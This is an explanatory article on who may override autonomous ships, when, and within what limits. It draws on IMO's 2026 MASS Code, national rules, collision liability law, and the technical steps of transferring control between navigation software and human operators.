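# Human Override of Autonomous Ships: Who May Take Control, When, and Within What Limits

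## What does it mean to override an autonomous ship?

On an autonomous ship, software does some of the work a crew would otherwise do, such as keeping a lookout, steering, and choosing a course around other traffic. People still supervise the software from the bridge or from a control room on land, and they can override it, which means taking the work back.

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous ships that is voluntary for now. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* defines a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS, as one that "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction". Under the code, to override is to "take over control of functions or systems that are under autonomous or remote operation".

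This definition is wider than the everyday sense of the word. It covers functions and systems, so a person who takes over the steering and leaves everything else to the software has performed an override. It also covers remote operation, so an officer on the bridge who takes control from a colleague steering the ship from land has overridden a person rather than software. However, IMO states in the preamble that enhanced automation does not by itself turn a ship into a MASS. Switching off the autopilot of an ordinary freighter is a similar action, but the Code does not cover it.

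### An ordinary passage

A coastal container ship might leave port in the evening with a few crew aboard while an operator watches it from a remote operations centre. People at such a centre can operate some or all of the ship's functions from a distance. "Operator" here means anyone, on board or ashore, who supervises the autonomous functions and may take control of them.

IMO divides navigation into four sub-functions, and software may perform any or all of them. On this passage, the autonomous navigation system performs all four. The system can navigate the ship without human intervention under specified conditions. It drafts the voyage plan from charts and other hydrographic data. The master, who is the one person responsible for the ship at any given time, then approves the plan. Under the Code, the system should not use or change a plan without that approval.

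Once at sea, the system has to maintain situational awareness. It detects what is around the ship, monitors the ship's own equipment, interprets both, and predicts what will happen next. Its inputs are cameras, radar and the transponder signals other ships use to broadcast their position. It uses this information to plan how to avoid collisions and groundings in accordance with COLREG, the international collision regulations of 1972. Finally, it keeps the ship on the planned track within preset limits and alerts the master if circumstances call for a departure from the plan.

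An hour out, the radar shows another ship five nautical miles away on the starboard bow. Whether this matters depends largely on two numbers, which officers on conventional ships use as well. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance at which the two ships will pass if neither changes course or speed. The time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) is how long it will be until then. If **r** is the other ship's position relative to one's own and **v** its velocity relative to one's own, then

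TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

CPA = |**r** + **v** × TCPA|

Suppose the container ship is heading north at 12 knots, and the other ship, three miles to the east and four to the north, is heading west at 12 knots. Relative to the container ship, the other ship moves west at 12 knots and south at 12 knots. The TCPA is 17.5 minutes and the CPA is about 0.7 nautical miles. If the container ship immediately turns 30 degrees to starboard and keeps its speed, the CPA grows to about 2 miles and the TCPA falls to a little over 13 minutes, ignoring the time the turn takes. A negative TCPA would mean that the ships are already moving apart. Both numbers hold only while neither ship manoeuvres.

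Throughout, the operator has been exercising supervisory control, which means watching a system that steers and correcting it where necessary. Under direct control, the operator would steer and set the speed. IMO uses both terms in the Code without defining either, but the distinction is standard in research on shore-based operation. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) distinguishes remote supervision, in which the operator monitors the ship and intervenes only when needed, from remote control, in which the operator controls it in real time. It describes the operator's work as a loop of monitoring, supervision, intervention and direct control.

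### From a veto to full manual control

Suppose the system proposes the 30-degree turn and the operator dislikes it. There are several things to do short of taking the wheel.

The mildest form of override is a veto, in which the operator refuses the turn and the system has to find another maneuver. Its practical effect depends on how the designers treat silence. If the system waits for approval and the operator doesn't respond, the ship stays on its old course, heading for the 0.7-mile pass. If the system turns unless somebody objects, the ship will turn without a response.

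With an adjusted command, the operator might change the turn to 40 degrees, or also order a lower speed, and the software carries out the amended order. A stop command aborts the manoeuvre or halts the ship. In a full override, the operator takes over the whole function, which for navigation means controlling the ship directly.

All of these are interventions, meaning human acts that change what the system is doing. IMO does not define "intervention", but the Code provides for people to "intervene and/or override" and, in the chapter on software, to "adjust or override system behaviour". The drafters evidently also had steps short of an override in mind.

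This ladder ranks interventions by how much of the work the person takes on, so a low-ranked intervention can still have drastic results. Ordering a stop, for example, takes one command. But a rudder needs water flowing past it, so a ship that has lost its speed soon loses most of its steering too, possibly in the path of the traffic that worried the operator.

A ship can also be in different states of control before anyone intervenes. The DFFAS+ Consortium (2022), an industry group within MEGURI2040, Japan's programme for crewless ships, set out five for its own system:

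1. Full Autonomous: no person takes part in handling the ship.
2. Monitoring Mind ON: the software navigates, and a person gives some thought to its condition from time to time, since there is no margin left before the ship drops to a lower state.
3. Monitoring with APPR (approval): a person checks the system now and then, and the autonomous functions run on that person's approval.
4. Track Control: a person has to keep a constant grasp of the ship and its surroundings.
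5. Manual: a person handles the ship or sets its heading.

The ship moves up and down this list during a voyage as the waters and conditions change. The consortium also wanted the ship to be able to function as a conventional one immediately in an emergency, with the captain able to handle it safely. According to the consortium, a self-driving car has to reach a high level of automation through its system alone, whereas a ship can reach it through the system together with the way people operate it. It named time as the biggest difference between the two, presumably because at sea there is usually time to bring a person in.

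Control can pass to that person in two ways. In a handover, the system starts the transfer because it has detected a situation it should not handle alone, as when the container ship's software detects a cluster of small echoes it cannot classify and requests help. In a takeover, the operator starts the transfer, as when the software accepts the 0.7-mile pass but the operator does not and takes the helm. Under IMO's definition, both end in an override.

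The difference affects how to staff a control room. Zhang and colleagues describe two roles under remote supervision. A backup operator evaluates the incoming information and decides whether to take control, while a passive operator stays on standby until the system issues an explicit request. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) explains that the European Maritime Safety Agency's risk-assessment tool for autonomous ships makes a similar division between active and passive monitoring by supervisors. Passive standby depends on the system detecting its own faults. If the software cannot detect a fault, it issues no request, and only someone who was already watching can catch the problem.

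### A camera fails, then the radar

The Code defines terms for how badly things have gone wrong, which are easier to follow with one example than from their definitions.

Each system on a ship has an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which it can operate as intended. For a lookout system that relies on cameras, these might include a minimum visibility and a working camera. The ship as a whole has an operational envelope, which describes its capabilities and limitations. IMO expects the envelope to include the area of operation, traffic conditions, environmental limits and the division of tasks between people and systems. Each autonomous system should also be able to detect whether it is still within its domain.

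Suppose the container ship's forward camera fails in clear weather, and the approved envelope allows the ship to sail on radar and transponder signals alone in those conditions. The lookout system has left its design domain, and the operator gets an alert. But radar and transponder signals still show the traffic, so the ship as a whole is still within its envelope. The voyage can continue in what IMO calls a degraded state, a deviation from normal that could lead to something worse.

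Then the radar fails too. The software still receives transponder signals, but it can no longer detect a small boat without a transponder. If no other part of the envelope fits, the ship has to enter a fallback state, a predefined state for when it cannot stay within the envelope, such as slowing down and holding position. If faults or failures put the ship outside its envelope and keep it from reaching a fallback state, the Code calls this an unsafe state. There should be contingency plans for deviations that go beyond the fallback states.

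The IMO Code is slightly inconsistent in its use of "fallback state". The chapter on system design puts the term in brackets after a phrase about continuing to operate at reduced performance, which sounds more like a degraded state under the Code's definitions. The chapter on operational context distinguishes the two states more carefully, so its usage is the one to follow.

If a ship has an officer on the bridge, its operational envelope may well include a mode in which that officer keeps the lookout by eye and steers. The ship can then stay within its envelope if the officer takes over when the radar fails. A remote operator has quite possibly lost the same camera and radar pictures as the software, and would then see no more than the system could. The same two faults can therefore call for a human override on one ship and a fallback state on another, depending on where the people are.

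### Who can take control of the ships now in service

IMO (2026) said when it announced the Code that the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships was limited, with a growing number in trials. The best-known autonomous ships still carry people who can take over.

*Yara Birkeland* is an electric container ship that carries fertiliser 11 nautical miles along the Norwegian coast, from Yara's plant at Porsgrunn to the port of Brevik, in about an hour. Yara says the ship made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, in March 2023. Commercial operations had begun in spring 2022, and two years after that the ship still had three people aboard to supervise it, which the company attributed to regulatory issues. The technology company Kongsberg has said that the crew shrank from five to three and would soon fall to two, when the technician moved ashore. Staff at the remote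 operations centre in Horten monitor the ship and can take control of it if necessary. People can therefore override the autonomous system from either the bridge or Horten, and those on the bridge could also override Horten.

The same centre monitors *Marit* and *Therese*, two electric cargo vessels belonging to the grocery company ASKO. Kongsberg named these three ships for a trial in which one chief engineer ashore would look after the machinery on all three. By mid-2026 that arrangement was in use on three ships, according to *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. *Marit* was designed to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, but while it awaited final approval it carried two people who could take control. The partners next want approval to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain. For now, the engineer responsible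 for the machinery is on land while the people who would take the helm are still on the ship, which is one reason to define override separately for each function.

Japan's *Genbu* is much larger, at 134 metres long with room for 700 standard containers, and runs a regular route from Kobe to Tokyo by way of Osaka, Nagoya, Shimizu and Yokohama. It passed the transport ministry's inspection as an autonomous ship on 28 January 2026 and entered commercial service two days later, according to Mynavi News' *新造定期内航コンテナ船「げんぶ」、世界初・自動運転レベル4相当での商用運航を開始* (2026). The programme's backers rate it "equivalent to Level 4", a term they borrowed from cars for convenience, meaning that it can navigate without human intervention in particular areas or conditions. Level 4 is easy to confuse with the fourth degree in an older IMO scheme, which means a fully autonomous ship.

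*Genbu* has a crew. The trade publication Riviera calls its voyages semi-autonomous, with the crew monitoring the system's performance. A shore centre in Nishinomiya and a second, trailer-mounted one monitor *Genbu* and the programme's three other ships by satellite, according to *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*, an article on Nippon.com. In March 2026 the Nishinomiya centre supported two of the ships at once. The article describes this work as monitoring and support and does not mention steering from land, so the crew would probably be the first to take control. One of the four ships, the passenger ferry *Olympia Dream Seto*, began service in December 2025 without making full use of its autonomous functions. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, reported that the operating company would do so only once the crew knew the system better.

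Survey and surveillance vessels have gone furthest in removing crew. *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre Norwegian vessel that maps and inspects the seabed, is operated entirely from land. The survey company Ocean Infinity carries out coastal surveillance in the Middle East with several uncrewed vessels, which it runs at once from an onshore centre. Haagensen (2026), a company executive, writes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* that its operators "monitor activity and intervene when required", but does not say how many vessels each operator oversees. Because these vessels have no one aboard, every override has to be sent over the communications link.

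## Who has the right, and the duty, to take control?

On a ship like the container ship above, the master, an officer on the bridge and an operator ashore might each be able to take the helm. The rules on who may do so and who must begin with the law for conventional ships, which still applies when software steers.

### The master's authority on a conventional ship

The central treaty is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Under its regulation V/34-1, no one, including the owner, the charterer and the operating company, may prevent the master from carrying out a decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for the safety of life at sea and the protection of the marine environment. For example, a company trying to keep its ship on schedule cannot forbid the master to slow down in fog.

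The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which SOLAS makes mandatory, requires the company to put this principle in writing. The company's safety management system, the procedures by which it runs its ships, must state that the master has "overriding authority" over decisions on safety and pollution prevention. "Overriding" here means that the master's decision on these matters prevails over the company's, whether or not a machine is involved.

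SOLAS regulation V/24 covers autopilots and systems that keep a ship on a planned track. In heavy traffic, poor visibility and other hazardous situations, the crew must be able to take manual control of the steering immediately. The officer of the watch must also be able to call without delay on a qualified helmsperson, who must be ready at all times to take over. A responsible officer must make or supervise the change from automatic to manual steering. The crew must test the manual steering after long use of the autopilot and before entering waters that demand special caution.

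The regulation does not define "immediately" in seconds. This rarely matters on a conventional ship, because the helmsperson is close to the wheel. The MASS Code uses the same word for its override controls, but the closest it comes to providing for a helmsperson is a general expectation that people will be ready.

The rules described so far give the master a right to decide and the crew a means of steering. The duty to use them comes largely from COLREG. Rule 2 leaves the owner, master and crew answerable for neglecting any precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen requires. An officer who sees the autopilot steering towards a rock and does nothing cannot use the fact that it was on as a defence.

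### What the MASS Code adds

IMO extends the ability to override beyond the master to everyone, on board or ashore, who is responsible for managing the ship's operations. They should be able to interpret what the system reports, supervise it, verify its decisions where appropriate, and intervene or override if required. The reason given in the Code is that operating a MASS without any human interaction "has limitations", so these people should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task".

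Read literally, that standard is impossible to meet, since any change of control during a manoeuvre carries some risk. The drafters probably meant that a takeover should not make things appreciably worse. But they did not write that, and the wording may matter if a lawyer ever has to argue whether an operator was ready enough.

The Code is also more specific about the ability to take control than about the duty to do so. People should be able to override "if required", and the master should have the means to intervene "when necessary", but the Code does not define when either condition is met. The duty to act comes mainly from COLREG and from the Code's provision that the master is responsible for the safe operation of the ship at all times, whatever the mode of operation.

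The MASS Code works function by function, so a ship does not reach a degree of autonomy at which human responsibility ends. Some press coverage describes the Code differently. *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026) says it covers four degrees of autonomy, from a crewed ship with decision support to one whose own systems determine its actions. Those degrees come from IMO's earlier review of its treaties, and the Code's chapters do not use them.

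An autonomous ship should always have a human master, who may be on board or at a remote operations centre. Several people may hold the post in turn during one voyage. A master ashore should have enough time to get to know the situation, the ship and the centre before taking over from a colleague.

The master should be on board whenever there are "crew or persons on board", which greatly restricts working from land. The container ship has a small crew, so its master has to sail with them, and the operator ashore is a different person with less authority. A company that wants to move its people ashore one at a time would have to move the master last, as the partners behind *Marit* plan to do.

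"Persons" is a broad word, though. It covers a pilot, or a technician who boards a crewless ship to repair a camera. It also covers people the ship rescues from the sea, who should have a way to talk to the remote operations centre, according to the chapter on search and rescue. Their rescue would put persons on board while the master was ashore, perhaps hundreds of miles away. IMO is unlikely to have intended that a master join them on the ship, but the rule contains no exception.

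### When the people in charge disagree

The IMO calls for "clear lines of authority and responsibility" between the crew and remote operators but does not define those lines. It also gives no general rule for who prevails when the two disagree, though some disputes have a fairly clear answer.

Suppose an operator ashore is steering a ship through a narrow channel and the master, on the bridge, wants to stop. The operator ought to give way, because the master is responsible for the ship and should have the means to intervene. But under the Code, only one location should be able to exercise control at a time, and the bridge has no express priority over the shore. If the operator is convinced that stopping in the channel would be worse and refuses to hand over control, the operator keeps steering even though the master has the authority to take over. How quickly the master can regain control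 depends on the ship's equipment.

Who should take control is even less clear in an emergency. When an emergency alarm sounds, "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control until the emergency is over. This lets several people act without setting an order of precedence among them. The master presumably comes first, but the company would have to decide in advance whether a remote operator takes precedence over a junior officer on the bridge.

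The master's position against the company looks weaker in the MASS Code than in older law. "Maintenance of the principle of the overriding authority of the master" appears there only in a list of matters that a company should consider when writing its procedures. However, IMO designed the Code to supplement SOLAS and the ISM Code, so its softer wording does not release a company from the firmer rules in either.

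A master who works ashore may still find that authority harder to use. The company cannot physically reach a captain at sea, but at a remote operations centre the company or a contractor controls the doors, the power supply and the software. The Code allows a separate company to run the centre under its own safety management system, provided that the documents establish how this system relates to the shipping company's. A remote operator could then have a different employer from the master. Regulation V/34-1 covers "any other person" as well as the owner and the company, so it should also stop the operator's employer from obstructing the master.

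On a conventional ship, an officer keeps the watch under standing orders while the master sleeps, and the master remains responsible throughout. The drafters considered special rules for delegating the master's tasks on a MASS, but the committee that adopted the Code agreed that there was no need for separate provisions "at this stage", according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). Whether an operator may veto a course change without waking the master is therefore left to the company's procedures and the master's own orders.

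The remote operator's legal status is only partly clear. Japan and the Russian Federation's *Introduction of maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS) operations in IMO instruments* (2022) listed high-priority gaps in the treaties, including the meaning of "master" and whether a remote operator counts as a seafarer. Under the Code, a remote operator needs qualifications at least equal to those in STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, but the Code's definition of the role does not describe the operator as a seafarer. Each flag State may decide whether to treat the centre as an extension of the bridge or engine room. If it does, STCW's watchkeeping rules would apply there too.

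According to IMO, one delegation objected to this last provision in May 2026 because it thought there was too little experience of remote operations centres to decide whether they could count as part of the bridge. The working group kept the text. The committee postponed the details by agreeing on three steps for training and watchkeeping: general provisions in the present Code, guidance while countries gain experience with it, and mandatory standards later.

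### A voluntary code with a narrow scope

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not yet binding. In the resolution that adopted it, IMO "invites" governments to give effect to it, and its provisions use "should" where SOLAS uses "shall".

The Code covers cargo ships to which the first chapter of SOLAS applies. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) gives the minimum size as 500 gross tonnage. The Code excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and ships on non-commercial government service. It applies where the flag State, the country in which the ship is registered, considers compliance with the other rules alone impracticable or insufficient. Morgan reports that IMO has postponed the question of passenger ships until there is more experience with cargo ships.

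The first chapter of SOLAS generally applies only to international voyages. *Yara Birkeland*, *Marit* and *Genbu* all trade within one country, so the international code for autonomous ships does not automatically cover them. *Olympia Dream Seto* is excluded because it is a ferry, and *Reach Remote 1*, at 24 metres, is almost certainly too small. The best-known autonomous ships are therefore outside the Code unless their governments choose to apply it, which IMO encourages for vessels under 500 gross tonnage. The master's discretion under SOLAS applies more widely, because the navigation chapter that contains it covers ships on all voyages, with few exceptions.

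Work on a mandatory version of the code should start in 2028. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) gives the planned dates as adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. IMO reports that several delegations in the working group called this timeline unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, though it may revisit that date.

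In the meantime, an experience-building phase is planned, in which governments and industry will report how the Code works in practice. The working group ran out of time to discuss the design of this phase, so that passed to the committee's next session, along with a reporting template and database specifications. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), the letter of invitation, gives the dates as 14 to 18 December 2026, so as of early October the committee has decided nothing further.

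The design of that template matters for override. If it has no field for occasions when a person took control, or when two people disagreed about who should, the drafters of the mandatory code will have little evidence to use when they reach the questions above. Some delegations already wanted attention to this area in May. One view on record was that the roles and responsibilities of the master and the remote operations centre need careful assessment. The Cook Islands expressed concern that the draft had not sufficiently taken the human element into account. The committee also deferred a Saudi Arabian proposal on interaction between people and automation to the experience-building phase.

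### Britain, Norway and Japan

For now, national authorities decide most of what matters to the ships in service.

British law is fairly flexible about where a master may be. The Merchant Shipping Act 1995 defines a master as including anyone, except a pilot, who has command or charge of a ship, and that definition does not require the person to be on board. For small commercial vessels, the third edition of the UK's Workboat Code has an annex on remotely operated vessels without a crew.

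The *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework*, from the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA), sets out a general training path that organisations may adopt. The MCA's existing guidance note, MGN 703, continues to apply unchanged. The MCA's *RO Training Descriptor* divides the path into phases. Candidates first complete a course and receive a certificate, a training record book and a logbook. They may not stand a watch, and so be left in charge of a vessel, until they have had training specific to that vessel, their company and their remote operations centre. They then gain experience in service until the company and a master vouch for them, after which they take a further course. The framework is a pilot scheme, and the MCA intends to review and amend it.

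Norwegian law lets the authorities permit autonomous sailing in specified coastal waters. In practice, people have come off the ships step by step, as with *Yara Birkeland* and *Marit*. This gives the authorities a say in who can take control at each stage, including whether anyone on board still can. The process is slow, and Yara's complaint about regulatory issues suggests that the owner sees this as a problem.

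In Japan, the transport ministry's approval of *Genbu* as an autonomous ship does not by itself change the master's duties. Article 10 of the Mariners Act requires the master to be on deck and command in person when the ship enters or leaves port, passes through a narrow channel or is otherwise in danger. On a route with five or six port calls, the master would have to do this often. A crewless *Genbu* would need a change to this rule or an exemption from it.

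These are differences of emphasis, and each country also has rules of the other kinds. But the differences show that an operator's right to take control in one country may not carry over to another. At IMO in May, one State reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters. A shore operator who is allowed to steer a ship out of its home port could, in principle, have to hand control to someone on board before the ship reaches its destination.

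### When is it a fault to override, or not to?

The MASS Code assigns responsibility for operating a ship safely but does not determine who pays after an accident or who faces punishment. *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* (Schuler, 2026) lists liability for the decisions of autonomous systems among the issues that IMO's review of its treaties left unresolved. IMO's Legal Committee has a separate programme of work on autonomous ships.

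Much of the world's collision law starts from a convention signed in Brussels in 1910, which makes each ship liable in proportion to its fault. If the collision was an accident, or nobody can establish its cause, each side bears its own loss. The fault is legally the ship's, so the owner normally pays for the negligence of the people who run it.

Suppose the operator in the container ship example decides that the predicted 0.7-mile pass is acceptable. The crossing ship then slows from 12 knots to 9, and the same formulas now give a CPA of zero in 20 minutes. The software fails to react, the operator does not look at the screen again, and the ships collide.

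Under COLREG, the container ship had to keep out of the way because the other ship was on its starboard side. The other ship should have kept its course and speed, so a court might well divide the blame. The container ship's operator was clearly negligent in failing to override, because the operator had a duty to watch, a display that showed the danger, and 20 minutes to act, and a turn would have prevented the collision.

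Small changes to the facts make it much less clear who was at fault. If the company had told the operator to stand by until the system raised an alert, and no alert came, the more serious fault may lie in that arrangement. If the communications link had failed, the operator may have had no way to override the system, and the question would then be whether the ship entered a suitable fallback state. The owner could be liable in each of these versions, but the differences matter a great deal to the operator, whose job or certificate may be at stake.

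An override can also be a mistake. Suppose the software had noticed the other ship slowing and proposed its 30-degree turn to starboard, which would have left a CPA of about 1.6 miles, but the operator, relying on the earlier figure, had vetoed it. The ship's records would then show that a person had rejected a safe alternative, which would look very bad in hindsight. The operator should be judged on whether a competent officer with the same information and the same time might have made the same decision.

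English courts have long made some allowance for decisions under pressure. In 1878 the steamer *Princess Alice* turned across the path of the collier *Bywell Castle* on the Thames, and more than 600 people died in the collision. The collier's crew had put the helm the wrong way at the last moment, but the Court of Appeal cleared the ship of blame, reasoning that people put in extreme danger by another ship's fault need not show perfect skill and presence of mind.

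It is uncertain how far this allowance helps an operator. It would probably not protect someone who created the emergency by ignoring the screen for 15 minutes. Also, in the *Bywell Castle* case the danger came from the other ship. If an operator's own software causes the danger, the people on the other ship could reasonably argue that the software and the operator belong to the same ship, so its owner should pay for the mistakes of both. The allowance might still count in the operator's favour at a disciplinary hearing.

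A fault-based system may also leave victims uncompensated. If software does something that neither its makers nor its owner could reasonably have foreseen, and the operator has no chance to correct it, there may be no fault to prove. This seems to be the best argument for strict liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy, which one State raised as a possibility in the May debate. Under strict liability the owner pays whether or not anybody was at fault, as tanker owners already do for most oil pollution. But it would not prevent a prosecutor or an employer from taking action against the operator.

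### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a person can be blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in her account the person at the controls takes the blame, which largely protects the system and the companies behind it.

This might happen under the MASS Code, which makes the master responsible at all times and says operators should always be prepared to take over. After an accident, a company could cite both provisions without having to show that the master or operator had a real opportunity to prevent it. Without a figure agreed beforehand for how many seconds an operator needs, the company could also easily claim that there were enough.

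Parts of the Code could support an operator's defence. IMO says that remote operators should not be given tasks they cannot carry out safely and effectively from where they are, and that they should have ample time and sufficient information before they assume responsibility. Those who develop, deploy or operate software should have mechanisms for accountability, and the software should be traceable to them. An operator who got an alert 30 seconds before impact could cite all of this. But because the Code is voluntary, a court may treat it only as evidence of good practice.

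Relieving people of responsibility altogether would also be a mistake. The master's accountability and authority support each other. A master can more easily refuse an order to sail into bad weather, or insist on more staff in the control room, when everyone knows that the master will have to answer for a wreck. The objection does establish that personal blame should depend on what the operator could actually see and do in the time available, and I think any fair tribunal could accept that.

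Under the Code, a ship's systems should log enough to reconstruct its operation completely, including the software's decisions, and investigators should have access to the data on request. The minimum storage period is 30 days, but a claimant generally has two years to bring an action under the 1910 convention. Somebody will probably secure the data at once after a serious collision, but after a minor one, or a near miss that leads to a disciplinary case months later, the log that could show whether the alert came in time may no longer exist.

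## How does control pass from the system to a person?

Several steps come between an alert and the first rudder movement a person orders, and any of them can go wrong. A log of the alert alone would not show whether the operator had a fair chance to respond.

IMO expects each ship to have a procedure for changing between modes of operation and criteria for when to change. Both belong in the ship's concept of operations, a document that describes the ship and how its owner intends to use it. The details will differ between ships, but a transfer to an operator ashore would probably go as follows.

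### From the alert to the first rudder order

The container ship's software detects the cluster of small echoes, cannot classify them, and raises an alert. Under the Code, only the operator in charge of the task should be able to acknowledge or silence the alert, but the master should receive it too. On this ship, the alert reaches an operator ashore and a master on board, and each may assume the other is dealing with it. An operator who watches several ships may also have delegated this one's alerts to a colleague's desk, as the Code allows. Silencing an alarm can feel like dealing with it, so designers would do well to separate acknowledging an alert from accepting control.

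A takeover skips this step and begins with the operator's request.

The ship's systems then have to check who is asking for control. IMO wants them to verify that data come from authorised sources, since an intruder who could imitate the operator could steer the ship. But the check can also lock out an authorised operator, for example because a password has expired. Checking identity and qualifications at the start of the watch is simpler, because taking control then needs only one deliberate action. But anyone who reaches an unattended desk could then take control of the ship. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a classification society, is a private body that sets technical rules for ships and surveys them for compliance. Its *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) requires someone to staff the operator's station throughout the designated periods of operation.

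Next, the operator needs to know the ship's current position, heading, speed, rudder angle and engine setting, the traffic around it, and any faults. IMO says it should be possible to transfer "all necessary information" but does not list what that includes. The most dangerous failure is probably a picture that looks live but is not. If the video freezes for ten seconds while the ship is moving at 12 knots, the ship will be about 60 metres from where the operator thinks it is.

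A handover can also easily omit what the software was about to do. An operator who takes the helm ten seconds before a planned turn, without knowing about it, may keep the ship on the course the software was about to change. The Norwegian classification society DNV has a category called supervised autonomy, in which the system acts without waiting for approval. According to DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*, the system still informs the operator of its planned actions in real time, and the operator can stop or override it.

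In a handover, the software should keep steering until the operator's acceptance arrives, because IMO wants no loss of control during a transfer. It should also be impossible to control the ship from two places at once. These requirements are hard to meet together over a radio link that sometimes loses messages. If the acceptance arrives but the ship's confirmation does not, the ship is under shore control while the operator believes that the software is still steering. Further confirmations do not solve this, since the last message could always be lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, and have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree.

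One way to prevent two stations from steering at the same time is to have a single device on the ship record who has control, and to make the rudder and engine accept commands only from the station on that record. The operator's display may still briefly show the wrong station in control. The device should be separate from the navigation software. The operator may be taking over because that software has gone wrong, so the override should work without its authorization.

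Once a person has control, the software's orders must stop reaching the equipment. If only some of them stop, an operator might be steering while the software still sets the speed, and find the ship slowing down in the middle of a turn. The software can usefully keep calculating and giving warnings after it has lost control. Whether it should also be able to refuse a dangerous order is a separate question.

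The rudder and engine also have to carry on smoothly, which engineers call bumpless transfer. Halfway through the 30-degree turn for the crossing ship, for example, the software is holding the rudder to starboard while the wheel on the operator's desk is in the middle. If the ship switches to obeying the wheel, the rudder returns to the middle. If the ship then steadied after only 15 degrees, it would pass the other at about 1.3 miles, instead of 2 with the full turn. Even on a straight course, an autopilot may be holding a few degrees of rudder against the wind, and the bow will drift if the new helmsman centres the rudder.

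To prevent such jumps, the new station can adopt the ship's current orders and hold them until the person moves a control, though over a slow link those orders may already be out of date. The station can also block the transfer until the person has lined up the controls by hand, which is safer but takes longer. SOLAS regulation II-1/31 already requires that thrust not change significantly when control of the engine passes between the bridge and the engine room. The Code's provision on transfers does not mention thrust or rudder angle, but a transfer that made either jump could hardly count as safe.

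Every station then has to show who has control. IMO wants the present control location clearly indicated both ashore and on board, and ABS requires every operator station to have a way to identify the system in control. These displays should show which station or system is actually controlling the rudder, since it may not be the one last selected. The 2017 collision of the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* resulted partly from confusion over which console controlled what.

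Finally, the ship and the centre log the transfer. A useful log would give separate times for the alert, the acceptance, the cut-off and the person's first order, and preserve what was on the operator's screen. If the ship's and the centre's clocks differ by 20 seconds, investigators may not be able to tell whether the operator acted before or after a warning.

### Giving control back to the software

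Returning the ship to autonomous operation requires the same steps in the other direction. The person should keep steering until the software has confirmed that it has control. Otherwise, the ship could be left with neither in control.

The software also has to be fit to resume control. IMO expects the design documents to list the conditions that must be met before anyone activates an autonomous function. A person might check that the radar is working again, visibility is within limits, and the small echoes are behind the ship.

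Even then, the software may resume control with an old objective. If the operator has gone a mile off the planned track to avoid traffic, the software might turn straight back towards the track, across the path of the ships the operator had just avoided. It should instead start from the present heading and speed, and show the operator its proposed route before it takes control. If that route changes the voyage plan, the master must approve it.

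Automatic resumption needs particular care because it could take the helm back from an officer who took over during a blackout. The ABS test programme includes a simulated blackout, after which the surveyor verifies, where the risk level calls for it, that the function resumes by itself. This is valuable on a ship that no one is steering. When a person has taken control, a sensible rule would let the software regain it only when a person returns it. The Code's provision on emergency alarms is similar, but it does not specify who decides when the emergency is over.

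### Is a remote override independent?

Under the Code, the means of overriding navigation should be simple to operate and independent of the systems they control, and should "allow for control to be taken immediately".

An officer on the bridge can have an override that fits this description well, such as a switch that disconnects the software from the steering gear and connects the wheel through its own wiring. *Manual alternate control systems* (2024), a section of the U.S. Code of Federal Regulations, shows more fully what independence involves. It requires manual controls that work in an emergency and after the automatic or remote system has failed. They must be readily accessible, suitable for prolonged use, and able to override automatic controls and, where applicable, interlocks, which are devices that block certain actions.

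An order from an operator ashore takes a much longer route to the steering gear, through the centre's network, a satellite or mobile link, the ship's antenna and the ship's own network. On a narrow reading of the Code, the override has to be independent only of the navigation software. A remote override could meet this requirement if separate equipment carried its orders to the steering gear, so a frozen navigation computer could not block them. On a broader reading, the override and the software should share no point of failure. Hardly any remote override would meet that requirement, since a blackout on board could disable both.

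The narrow reading fits the wording better, but it makes much depend on the link. Under the chapter on connectivity, a single failure should not reduce the link's capacity. A coastal ship might try to meet this standard with one satellite and one mobile connection, but the two may share a mast, a router or a power supply, and mobile coverage ends some distance from the coast. If capacity does fall, data should be sent in the order of priority set out in the concept of operations. The chapter does not rank override commands, though very little should come ahead of them.

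Research on this weak point is thin. Neurohr and colleagues cite a review of hazard analyses for automated ships, which found that only one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), had been applied with explicit attention to communication between the ship and the centre. STPA treats safety as a control problem and looks beyond individual component failures. An analyst might take the order "transfer steering to shore" and ask what happens if it arrives late, at the wrong moment or never. This can reveal dangers that exist even when all the equipment is working.

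The Code requires an override only at locations from which people can control navigation. A crewless ship that people can steer only from land could therefore apparently comply without having override controls on board. If such a ship lost its link to land completely, no one could intervene.

### Is it immediate?

Distance alone imposes a minimum delay. A geostationary satellite is about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, so a signal from ship to shore travels at least 71,600 kilometres, which takes 0.24 seconds. The operator's order takes just as long to reach the ship. About half a second therefore passes between an event in front of the ship and the ship receiving a response, not counting the time the operator needs to think. This delay is less than a hundredth of a second for a satellite 550 kilometres up, and almost zero for a mobile mast on the coast.

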